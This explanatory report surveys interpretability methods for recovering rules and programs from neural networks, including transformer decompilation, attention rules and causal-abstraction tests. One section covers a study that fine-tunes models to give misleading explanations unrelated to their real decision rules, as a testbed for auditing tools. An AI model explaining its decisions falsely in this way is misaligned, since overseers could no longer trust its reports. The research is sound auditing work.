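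The rule also helps identify the cause. Publications in LUBM have no incoming links, and the networks in these experiments pass information along the direction of the links. The network therefore can't distinguish a publication whose label is missing from an object about which nothing is known. If it scores that object high enough for "publication", it classifies everything else as a publication too, partly because the restriction that makes the rules provable, having no negative weights, prevents further information from lowering the score.

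## Can programs or rules be recovered from transformers?

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, computes during each run which parts of its input to combine, whereas a graph network passes information along links that people have already recorded. A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, usually words or pieces of words, but it can also be a customer's payment history, with one token, "paid" or "missed", for each month.

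A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the sequence. At first this list encodes only the token and its position. Each layer then adds its results to the list, which researchers call the residual stream. A layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and a small feedforward network (MLP), which processes each position separately. An attention head assigns weights that sum to 1 to the current and earlier positions, then retrieves the weighted average of what those positions hold.

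Because sequences can have any length, researchers have mostly looked for programs instead of rules with a separate condition for each position.

### From automata to RASP

Before transformers, sequence models were usually recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a running state. In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav extracted finite automata from such networks. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each input. For example, two states can record whether a customer has missed an even or an odd number of payments, since each "missed" switches the state and each "paid" leaves it unchanged. The researchers queried a network about chosen sequences, built an automaton that fitted the answers, and used counterexamples to improve it.

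A transformer has no running state of this kind, because every position can read all the earlier ones directly. In 2021 the same three researchers proposed RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's:

- "Select" determines which positions each position reads.
- "Aggregate" averages the values found there.
- Element-wise operations compute a new value at each position from the values already there.

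Suppose a bank wants to know whether a customer has missed more than half of her payments. A RASP program can select every month, average a value that is 1 for "missed" and 0 for "paid", and check whether the average is above 0.5. The same steps work whether the payment record covers 6 months or 60 months.

Tracr, a 2023 compiler by David Lindner and co-authors, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Several groups then recovered programs from the transformers it produced. These results can be checked against the original programs, but the weights implement a program only because Tracr compiled them from one. A trained transformer might compute the same outputs in a much messier way.

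### Translating a trained transformer

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract programs from small transformers trained by standard methods. They translate each transformer exactly into a very long program, then remove as much of the program as they can.

Programs in their language, D-RASP, begin with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. The "select" operation scores each pair of positions by comparing their variables, and "aggregate" converts the scores into weights as an attention head does. The "project" operation turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

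The exact translation depends on an assumption about layer normalisation, which divides the numbers in the residual stream by their standard deviation before a head or an MLP reads them. The standard deviation differs from input to input, but Huang and colleagues assume that a fixed multiplier can replace the division without changing the model's outputs. They prove that a transformer for which this is exactly true has an equivalent D-RASP program, which they can write down from the weights. The program's variables also determine the residual stream at every layer, so the translation preserves the intermediate steps as well as the outputs.

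The program is long because every route information can take through the network gets its own variable. The translation has 56 lines for a model with one layer of four heads and 16,201,616 lines for a model with four such layers. The number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 at the start to 2,000 before the last layer. Each of the last layer's four heads compares every pair of those variables, which accounts for 16 million of the lines.

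The simplification has three stages.

1. The researchers attach an adjustable gate to each connection and train the gates to close as many as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original. They first prune connections in groups, so they never have to write out all 16 million lines. They also train the fixed multipliers that replace layer normalisation.
2. They try to replace each MLP with simple functions from a library, such as "set the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0".
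3. They try to replace the tables of numbers used in comparisons with conditions such as "same token" or "one position back". Where no condition works, they train a table with few non-zero entries, all whole numbers.

### What the programs look like

The 56-line and 16,201,616-line translations both come from models that find the most frequent character in a string. After pruning, each has three lines:

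1. Average the token variable over all positions so far, with equal weights.
2. Turn the averages into a score for each character.
3. Convert the scores into probabilities.

The first line produces a histogram. Suppose the string is "a b a c", with a start marker before it and a separator after it. At the separator, "a" has a share of 2/6 and every other token has 1/6, so "a" gets the highest score. The program has no "select" line because every position counts equally.

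Copying a string in which no token repeats takes two attention steps. The program first records at each position which token came just before it. It then finds the position whose recorded token matches the current token and outputs the token there. If the string is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the program has just written 23, it finds the position after 23 and writes the 6 there. Researchers had already found this mechanism in language models, where they call it an induction head.

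The program also indicates that this method can fail when a symbol repeats. If 23 occurred twice, followed once by 6 and once by 8, the program would find two matches and have no way to choose between them. Huang and colleagues trained models to copy strings made of only two symbols, so symbols had to repeat, and the best model got none of the longest test strings right.

Another program checks whether brackets are balanced and nested at most four deep. Attention computes averages, so the model gets each token's share of the string so far, not its count. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share equals that of one bracket. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 2/4 for "open" and 1/4 for "close". The difference between "open" and "close" equals the marker's share, so one bracket is still open. The program allows another opening bracket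 while the difference is less than four times the marker's share, a closing bracket while it is above zero, and the end of the string only when it is zero.

### When the method works

According to an earlier conjecture, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if the task has a short RASP program. Huang and colleagues therefore expected to find programs mainly in models that generalise to longer inputs. They trained models on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The tasks included sorting, counting, copying and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a simple rule. For each task, they kept the model that generalised best.

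| | Tasks where the model generalised | Of these, decompiled | Tasks where it did not | Of these, decompiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

One of the failures was parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones. The two-state automaton for missed payments performs this task. The best transformer was right on 93.9% of the shorter strings but only 63.2% of the longest ones. So even when a task has a tiny program in one formalism, a transformer may not learn anything as simple.

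The link between recovering a program and generalisation is strong, but there are exceptions. Huang and colleagues also trained ten models from different random starting weights for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. At least three of these 80 models yielded a program without generalising. For one copying task, all ten models generalised but only seven yielded a program.

On the formal languages, the method failed for five models that generalised perfectly to the longest strings, because a fixed multiplier could not replace their layer normalisation. One of these models handled brackets nested up to three deep. The method worked for models with limits of two, four and twelve, so a short program for a limit of three surely exists, but this model may not compute its answers that way. Huang and colleagues treat failures on models that don't generalise as findings about those models.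 The bracket model does generalise, so it is harder to tell whether the network is complicated or the method is too narrow.

Good performance on familiar lengths does not guarantee that a program can be recovered either. Six models were at least 99.4% accurate on the shorter strings but failed on longer ones. Huang and colleagues recovered programs for three of the six when they required a match only on the shorter strings. For the other three, replacing layer normalisation with a fixed multiplier left almost no agreement with the original model.

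### What "causally faithful" means here

Huang and colleagues call a program causally faithful if it matches the model on at least 90% of test inputs. This is a strict measure of fidelity because the program must match the model's prediction at every position where training gave the model a target. To sort a list of 100 numbers, for example, a model makes 101 predictions, including the end marker. If mismatches were independent, the program would have to agree with the model on about 99.9% of individual predictions to match it on 90% of whole lists.

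The way the researchers obtain the program adds evidence that fidelity alone would not. A method like TREPAN, which learns only from the network's answers, could find a histogram program for any network that names the most frequent character. Here the histogram comes from attention heads in the model, and the researchers have checked that the model still works with nearly everything else removed. However, the later stages also fit new functions and tables to the model's behaviour, so not every part of the final program comes directly from the weights. (Whether a different program would fit equally well is a separate question.)

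Models trained from different random starting weights often yield the same program. On the task of finding the most frequent character, all ten models yielded the same program, although the pruned networks had seven different structures. The attention heads that build the histogram can be in different places in the network, and the program doesn't specify where. Results were less uniform on other tasks, such as copying strings in reverse, where nine models yielded four different programs.

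Huang and colleagues do not claim that the method works for language models. Their networks have at most four layers, use an older way of encoding positions, and were each trained on a single task. They think a simple RASP program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, because its training data are so varied. A language model might still contain short programs for particular tasks, and the presence of induction heads makes this plausible, but they leave testing this to future work.

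### A transformer designed to become code

Researchers can train a transformer whose parts are easier to translate into programs, instead of simplifying an ordinary one. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such model, the Discrete Transformer. Its residual stream is a list of numbers, each in its own position. Each layer appends its results to this list instead of adding them to the existing numbers, so later results can't mix with earlier ones.

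After training, each attention head copies one number from one position. Each MLP consists of small modules that usually take just two numbers and return one. Early in training, a head or module blends many possible inputs. As a setting called the temperature gradually falls, the blend narrows to a definite choice of inputs.

The researchers then extract the code in three steps.

1. For each attention head, they test two hypotheses on validation data. The head may always read from a fixed distance back, such as the previous position, or it may read the largest or smallest value within a window.
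2. For each small module, they record its inputs and outputs and run symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits them.
3. Starting from the output, they work backwards and replace every intermediate value with its formula or copying rule. The result is a short Python program.

One task is to compute the "exclusive or" of the last two bits of a sequence. To do this, one attention head can fetch the previous bit, y, and a module can combine it with the current bit, x, using a formula such as x + y − 2xy.

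This is an eclectic method, like HERETIC, so a formula that fits a module on the validation data might be wrong elsewhere. Some heads match neither hypothesis, and the researchers report that these are redundant or too weak to affect the result. They describe the final code as a close approximation of the network over the relevant inputs. On tasks that both methods can handle, they report about the same success as MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks. Unlike MIPS, their method can handle tasks with continuous intermediate values.

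Zhang and colleagues also show that changing the architecture's constraints can lead to different but equivalent programs for the same task. This is useful for someone who wants working code, but the code then reflects the designers' choices as well as the task. The method does not apply to existing language models, because the network must have this structure from the start of training.

### Formulas for single neurons

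Another approach is to describe one part of a large network at a time. In 2020 Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas wrote logical formulas for individual neurons. They used data that people had labelled with concepts, such as "water" or "blue", and chose a cutoff above which a neuron counted as active. A search program then combined the labels with "and", "or" and "not" to match the cases where the neuron was active. One of the formulas was "(water or river) and not blue".

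A formula's score is the number of cases where the formula is true and the neuron is active, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. If a neuron is active in 100 places, a formula is true in 80, and both happen in 60, the score is 60/120, or 0.5. Longer formulas matched the neurons better than single labels did. Some of these formulas described a coherent idea, while others joined unrelated ones. In networks trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, many neurons relied on superficial cues, such as particular words.

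These formulas describe when a neuron is active but not how the network activates it, and they can use only concepts that somebody has labelled.

### Rules for attention

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) derive rules from the weights of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, instead of from labelled examples. The rules connect the input features that an attention head reads to the output features it produces. One sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites internal values as combinations of a few features, supplies the input features, and another supplies the output features.

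Two kinds of score, both taken directly from the weights, determine whether an output feature is active. The value score of an input feature measures how strongly that feature promotes or suppresses the output feature when the head attends to it. The attention score of a pair of input features measures how strongly a feature at the current token (the query) draws attention to a feature at an earlier token (the key).

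To compute the output feature at the current token, one proceeds as follows.

1. For each position up to the current one, take every pair of query and key features, multiply their two activations by the pair's attention score, and add up the results.
2. Apply the exponential function to each total, and divide by the sum over all positions. This gives attention weights that add up to 1.
3. At each position, multiply each input feature's activation by its value score and add up the results.
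4. Multiply each position's sum by its attention weight, add everything up, and set the result to 0 if it is negative.

Friedman and colleagues derive three kinds of rule from this calculation.

- A skip-gram rule applies when a pair has a high attention score and its key has a high value score. An example is "a Canadian city, then later 'speaks', so promote 'English'".
- An absence rule applies when a key attracts attention but has a low value score. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" should suppress "English", even though Montreal is a Canadian city.
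- A counting rule arises when promoting and suppressing pairs compete, so the result depends on how often each occurs.

An absence rule can work just by diverting attention. One feature in the first layer is active when "://" appears and "com" follows, as at the end of a web address, but is suppressed if "twitter" also appears. The value score is 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter", so "twitter" hardly lowers the feature directly. Instead, it takes attention away from "://", because "com" attends more to "twitter". Suppose "://" has a weight of 3 before normalisation and all other tokens together have 1. Then "://" gets 75% of the attention. Adding a "twitter" with a weight of 6 reduces this to 30%, and a second one reduces it to 19%. Morris and Horrocks found the same kind of dilution in graph networks that average over neighbours.

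### How well the attention rules predict

Each output feature has about 600 million possible pairs of query and key features. Friedman and colleagues take the 100 keys with the highest value scores, and for each key the 100 queries with the highest attention scores. They then rank these 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by using a small set of training examples to estimate how much each pair affects the output feature.

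The resulting description is a list of skip-gram rules joined with "or". It predicts that a feature is active if, for at least one rule, the query is active at the current token and the key is active at that token or an earlier one.

To test the rules, they chose 100 features at random from each attention head. For each feature, they collected the texts that activated it most strongly and an equal number of random texts that did not activate it at all. They measured precision (the share of predicted activations that were real), recall (the share of real activations that the rules predicted), and the F1 score.

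By both measures, skip-gram rules are a fairly good approximation, and the approximation improves as the list gets longer. Ranking pairs by their estimated effect gives higher recall with fewer rules, but lower precision. Features in later layers generally have lower F1 scores and need more rules. Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well.

The test is fairly easy, though. Half of the examples are positive, so a rule that always predicted "active" would have an F1 score of 67%. Random texts also rarely resemble the texts that activate a feature, so the test includes few near misses. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the test less sensitive to poor precision. They also set precision to 1 when a description predicts no activations, which inflates the precision of descriptions that rarely apply.

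A hundred rules is also a lot for one feature, though some features have rules that are easy to read. One first-layer feature depends mainly on "If" followed later by "then". Another is active in texts about cars, with rules such as "vehicle" followed by "sober" or "cruise". GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, each with an autoencoder of 2,048 features, so at 100 rules per feature, describing them all would take about 29 million rules, for a model with roughly 124 million weights.

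Absence rules seem to be common, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the first layer. Over a quarter of features there have one according to the abstract, and over a third according to the introduction. According to the results section, a majority of features across all layers have one, and the share grows in later layers.

These figures are rough estimates. Friedman and colleagues take a feature's strongest query and key, then look for a "distractor", another key that draws more attention from the same query and has a negative value score. With over 24,000 input features, some distractors may turn up by chance and have little effect. Running the same search on a network with random weights would show how many to expect by chance.

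An intervention provides better evidence that absence rules matter. For first-layer features, the researchers added one to four copies of a distracting word to the beginning of texts that contained a skip-gram pattern. On average, the output feature became weaker with each extra copy. In ordinary text, 5% to 25% of the examples that match a skip-gram pattern also contain a distractor. Anyone who looked only at the texts that activate a feature most strongly would probably miss these cases. The researchers have only a few examples of counting rules, such as a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times.

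The rules have large gaps. They cover attention heads but not MLPs, and the output features have no formal description. The rules can name words in the first layer, where input features correspond to particular tokens, but in later layers someone has to work out what the input features stand for.

### Do neurons have one main meaning?

Friedman and colleagues used sparse autoencoders partly because individual neurons had seemed impossible to name, since many responded to apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons because they rarely occur together.

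In an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that this explanation, which he had helped to propose, was mostly wrong. A famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes have the opposite effect.

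He calls the more general pattern recursive generalisation. A neuron begins with one meaning and gains related ones. One language-model neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata also estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, have one main meaning. In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a newer model, he counted "poles", which seem to be the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activation. He estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

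The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, welcomed the work but warned that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models, tools and standards. Random sampling error in the GPT-2 XL figure is only about four percentage points either way. The figure depends much more on what counts as one main meaning.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thought it defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still looked like mixtures. Hindustan Times reported that he also worried that understanding part of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete understanding. The newspaper gave the example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a dangerous plan only when a neuron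 for socks is also active.

A logical rule that uses a neuron depends less on the neuron's main meaning than on exactly when it is active. If a rule uses the "do it yourself" neuron as a predicate, its condition is something like "contains 'iy' or 'diy' or 'do it yourself'", whether we call that one meaning or three. A reader who knows it only as the "iy" neuron would apply the rule to the wrong texts. The V-shape neuron raises a similar problem. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reported that a 30 October revision of the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. "V shape" is a better name than "cat or car" only if it correctly predicts how the neuron responds to other pointed and rounded things.

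Even on Cammarata's estimate, longer rules would often include a condition without a single main meaning. If 90% of neuron poles have a single main meaning and a rule combines poles at random, the chance that all of them have one is about 59% for a rule with five poles and 35% for a rule with ten. Rules don't combine neurons at random, so the true figures could be higher or lower. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and its technical companion paper was not yet out when IBTimes UK reported on the essay.

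## Does matching behaviour show that the model computes that logic?

Huang and colleagues derived their RASP programs by pruning the model, which ties each program to particular parts of the network. For many other extracted rules and formulas, the only evidence is that they gave the same outputs as the model in tests. Suppose a formula and a model agree on all of 1,000 randomly chosen inputs. If they disagree on a share p of all inputs, the chance of finding no disagreement in the tests is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is about 5% when p is 0.3%, so the tests rule out a disagreement rate above 0.3% with 95% confidence.

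A bank with a million applicants could still have 3,000 for whom the formula gives the wrong answer. If the formula fails for one applicant in 10,000, the 1,000 tests have a 90% chance of including no such applicant. The bound also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. It would not apply if the bank started lending to businesses, or if someone deliberately searched for applicants on whom the formula and the model disagree.

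As with the three loan networks, even a formula that matches the model on every possible input may not describe how the model computes its outputs. Both of these formulas compute "exclusive or":

- (p or q) and not (p and q)
- (p and not q) or (q and not p)

| p | q | p or q | p and q | p and not q | q and not p | Exclusive or |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
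| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the input (1, 1), "p or q" and "p and q" are both true, while "p and not q" and "q and not p" are both false. Two networks that follow different formulas therefore have different intermediate values, even though their outputs are always the same.

If two formulas give the same outputs, more tests of the outputs can't show which one a network follows. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Same behavior, different mechanism* that if an experiment gives the same results for two mechanisms, no number of trials can reliably show which one is present. Their example is two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose input-output behaviour is identical at the moment of measurement. Recording a single unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right mechanism after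 about 17 trials.

### Swapping values between two inputs

Researchers usually look for evidence about a network's steps by intervening inside it. The main framework for this is causal abstraction, which Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern set out in 2019. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step of the algorithm affects the output in the same way as changing the corresponding part of the network. The usual test is an interchange intervention, which replaces a value computed for one input with the corresponding value computed for another.

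Take the algorithm "compute v = b and c, then approve if a or v" and the loan network that has a hidden neuron for "b and c".

1. Match v to a part of the network, here the hidden neuron.
2. Choose a base input and a source input. Let the base be (0, 1, 1), an applicant with a steady income and a clean record, and let the source be (1, 0, 0), an applicant with only collateral.
3. Work out the algorithm's output for the base if v had its value from the source. The base has a = 0 and the source has v = 0, so the algorithm refuses.
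4. Run the network on the source and record the hidden neuron's activation, which is 0. Then run the network on the base, but replace that neuron's activation with the recorded one. The network refuses too.
5. Repeat this for other pairs. The share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Both applicants would normally get the loan, so an ordinary test on either would not produce this refusal. The network matches the algorithm on all 64 pairings of the eight kinds of applicant.

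The loan network with a separate hidden neuron for each kind of applicant has no step that computes "b and c". The best single match for v is the neuron for (0, 1, 1), which gives the right output on 60 of the 64 pairs, or 94%. It fails when the source is (1, 1, 1) and the base has no collateral. The algorithm then approves because v is 1, but the neuron for (0, 1, 1) is off for this source, so the network refuses. Because a network can score this high without computing "b and c", it is worth checking where interventions fail as well as how often.

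In larger networks, the value of one variable may depend on many neurons at once. Atticus Geiger and co-authors therefore developed distributed alignment search, which trains an alignment map φ to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates. Researchers swap the chosen coordinates and convert the result back:

new activations = φ⁻¹(φ(base), with the chosen coordinates from φ(source)).

The map is usually a rotation, so that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of neurons.

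### One small network, thousands of explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether such criteria lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or, which was small enough for them to search through the possible explanations systematically. They tried two strategies:

- "Where-then-what" starts with a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections. A circuit is perfect if it still gives every correct answer after the researchers delete the rest of the network. They then label each neuron in the circuit with a logic gate, such as "and", that is consistent with its activations.
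- "What-then-where" starts with an algorithm and looks for groups of neurons that match its intermediate values. A match is perfect if the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

Starting from circuits, they found 85 perfect ones. Each had about 536 consistent sets of gate labels on average, which gives 45,543 explanations in total. Starting from algorithms, they tested only two formulas for exclusive or and found 159 perfect ways to match them to groups of neurons, with at least one for each formula. They counted 56 formulas for exclusive or that a network of this depth could implement, so testing the rest might have turned up many more matches.

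Two explanations count separately if they use different formulas or place the same formula in different parts of the network, so neither number is a count of different algorithms. A single neuron can also fit several labels. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 0.9 when both are. With a cutoff of 0.3 the neuron computes "or", and with a cutoff of 0.7 it computes "and". Arguably it computes neither, because its activation rises with the number of inputs that are on. Some of the 45,543 explanations may therefore come from forcing yes-or-no labels on graded values. A perfect circuit also shows only that its parts can compute "exclusive or" by themselves, not that the full network relies on them alone.

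Other networks have the same problem. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced these numbers but did not make the explanation unique.

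### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies, including the pragmatic one that an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network. Zhengxuan Wu and co-authors made this argument in 2024 in response to Aleksandar Makelov and co-authors, who had warned that swapping values can activate normally dormant pathways. Part of their reply was that the resulting explanations still predict what the network does and let people manipulate it.

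People who want a unique explanation could set stricter criteria. Preferring the circuit with the fewest parts did not single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They think it is more promising to require that an explanation account for all of the network's states and give causal grounds for whatever it leaves out. They also suggest testing each explanation against several independent criteria, but accept that uniqueness may be unattainable. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

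How much this matters depends on the claim. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses an applicant's age doesn't need a unique circuit, as long as the acceptable explanations all include age or all leave it out. If only some include it, the auditor can't yet tell whether the model uses age.

Several explanations can also be true at once. The loan applicant with collateral, a steady income and a clean record has two sufficient reasons for approval, and a network could have a separate route for each. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and distinguishes it from underspecification, where the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations. Researchers can address underspecification by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, but overdetermination requires more targeted interventions. Deleting the collateral route would not change this applicant's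 approval, so a researcher who tried only that might wrongly conclude that collateral does not affect the network's decisions.

Later work has found the same problem in real language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports evidence that explanations are still not unique in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes small circuits that each reproduce the behaviour on the same task but hardly overlap. It concludes that these circuits are still causally relevant, and that a task may have many equivalent mechanisms. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of the neurons that a typical demonstration would report. Other subsets often work equally well when the model is uncertain, but less often when it is sure of its answer.

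Conclusions can also depend on the choice of intervention. In the same study, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with those from another input. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a case in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about one behaviour, and a third found both partly correct.

He and colleagues show that researchers can make firm claims about a model without a unique explanation of how it works. They trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a binary sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 were 100% accurate. They counted a set of hidden units as carrying the answer if swapping its values between inputs changed the output as expected more than 90% of the time. The smallest such set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The claim "some set of at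 most three units carries the answer" can be true of a network even if it has several such sets.

They also calculate how many interventions such a claim requires. Let D be the average information each intervention provides for distinguishing the actual mechanism from the closest one that would make the claim false. To be certain of eventually confirming a true claim, with at most a 5% risk of confirming a false one, a researcher needs at least ln(20)/D interventions on average, or about 300 if D is 0.01. In language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits. These claims concern which components carry an answer, or how many do, not the formula the model uses to compute it.

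### When the alignment map does the work

An alignment map can make interchange interventions succeed even when the model doesn't compute the proposed algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the alignment map φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs the task, under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that every output has some pattern of activations that produces it.

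The loan network with one hidden neuron for each kind of applicant shows why. Its hidden layer identifies the applicant completely, so a sufficiently complicated map can work out which values came from the base and which from the source, then choose activations that give the output the algorithm requires. The network still has no step for "b and c", but with such a map the accuracy rises from 94% to 100% because the map performs the computation that the test is meant to detect in the network.

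Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences like "Ann and Ben went to the bank, and Ben gave a form to", where the next word should be "Ann". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a complex non-linear map, the interventions were 100% accurate even in networks with random weights, which can't do the task. A linear map came close to 100% only in a fully trained model.

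The non-linear map did much worse when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training data, so testing on new kinds of input can expose some false matches. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network encodes the variable linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

However, members of the same group showed that linear maps can fail as well. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from 2024, has a variable for carrying the one in addition. The base was 27 + 64, which equals 91. The source, 18 + 11, involves no carry, so replacing the base's carry variable with the source's should change the answer to 81.

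Rotations had failed to produce this effect reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear map succeeded. The map connected two perpendicular directions in activation space. One separated problems with a carry from those without, and the other raised or lowered the answer by ten. Deleting both directions barely reduced the model's accuracy, from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests that the model does not normally use them to add, although other parts of it might have compensated for the loss.

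The researchers also tested a deliberately absurd algorithm that makes a verb singular if the subject is a man and plural if the subject is a woman, as in "the woman next to the counter are". No competent English speaker or model follows this rule, yet they found a linear map under which changing the subject's gender changed the number of the verb. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

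Both papers support running the same analysis on a network with random weights, a precaution that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. If a method also finds the proposed algorithm in a random network, finding it in the trained network is weak evidence that the trained network computes it.

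### Rules planted in language models

Another approach is to train models on rules the researchers already know, then test whether anyone can recover them. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to follow randomly generated decision trees. In one scenario, the model reads ten facts about a car, such as its brand, colour and price, and answers whether to buy it. Each tree uses between one and four of these facts.

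Suppose a model recommends cars with leather interiors below $52,500 and cars with cloth interiors above that price. The researchers trained models under three conditions:

- No explanation: the model learns only to answer "yes" or "no".
- Faithful explanation: it also learns to give the real reason, such as "yes, because the interior is leather and the price is below $52,500".
- Misleading explanation: it learns the same decisions but gives reasons from an unrelated tree, such as "yes, because it has all-wheel drive and over 350 horsepower".

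GPT-5.1 then received ten cars with the model's answers and wrote a rule that seemed to explain them. In some trials it also received the model's stated reasons or the output of one interpretability tool. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 other cars. The score is the share of those cars on which GPT-4.1's answer matched the model's, so it measures the rule's fidelity. The table gives averages over this scenario and two others, choosing films and detecting policy violations.

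| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

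When the model's explanations were faithful, they did at least as well as every internal tool. Otherwise, the two gradient-based methods, gradients and relevance patching, added about 3 to 5 percentage points, and the other tools gave no reliable benefit. Gradients measure how strongly a small change in each part of the input would affect the answer, and relevance patching modifies this calculation. The logit lens converts activations from intermediate layers into scores for the next word, and circuit tracing follows influences between features through the network.

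Zhong and colleagues also examined why the tools differed. They used each tool to score the importance of the five yes-or-no facts about each car, then checked what the scores depended on. Whether a fact was in the planted rule accounted for over half of the variation in scores with relevance patching, but only about 2% with the logit lens. With the logit lens, 47% of the variation depended on which fact was being scored. A tool can thus detect that the model has read the car's colour without showing whether colour affects the decision.

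Even the successful tools helped only modestly. With trees that used four facts, every method scored between 57% and 61%, not much better than chance. Knowing the form of a rule in advance can apparently help about as much as looking inside the model. A program given only the ten examples and the fact that the rule was a decision tree, with no access to the model's internals, came close to the gradient-based methods. It generated trees that fitted the examples and took a vote among them, scoring 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions.

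The misleading models followed their trees as well as the faithful models did, so their correct decisions gave no sign that their verbal explanations were false. But an auditor could check those explanations against the models' decisions. For example, a misleading model can give all-wheel drive and high horsepower as its reason for buying one car and for rejecting another. Because the false rule is unrelated to the real one, it should match the model's answers only about half the time, and the chance of it matching all ten examples is about one in a thousand. This may be why the false explanations lowered GPT-5.1's score by only about 2 points.

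Zhong and colleagues kept models that matched their decision trees on more than 95% of validation inputs, so each tree describes its model's behaviour well. They do not claim that the models compute answers with explicit decision trees. The leather-and-price rule is an exclusive or, so a model could follow it using either of the formulas given earlier. The tests used a small model, artificial rules and ten randomly chosen examples. An auditor who could choose which cars to ask about might do better.

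### What each kind of evidence establishes

These kinds of evidence answer different questions, so a good result from one can't make up for the absence of another.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fidelity in random tests | An upper limit on how often the logic and the model disagree, for inputs drawn in the same way | Behaviour on other inputs, and the model's steps |
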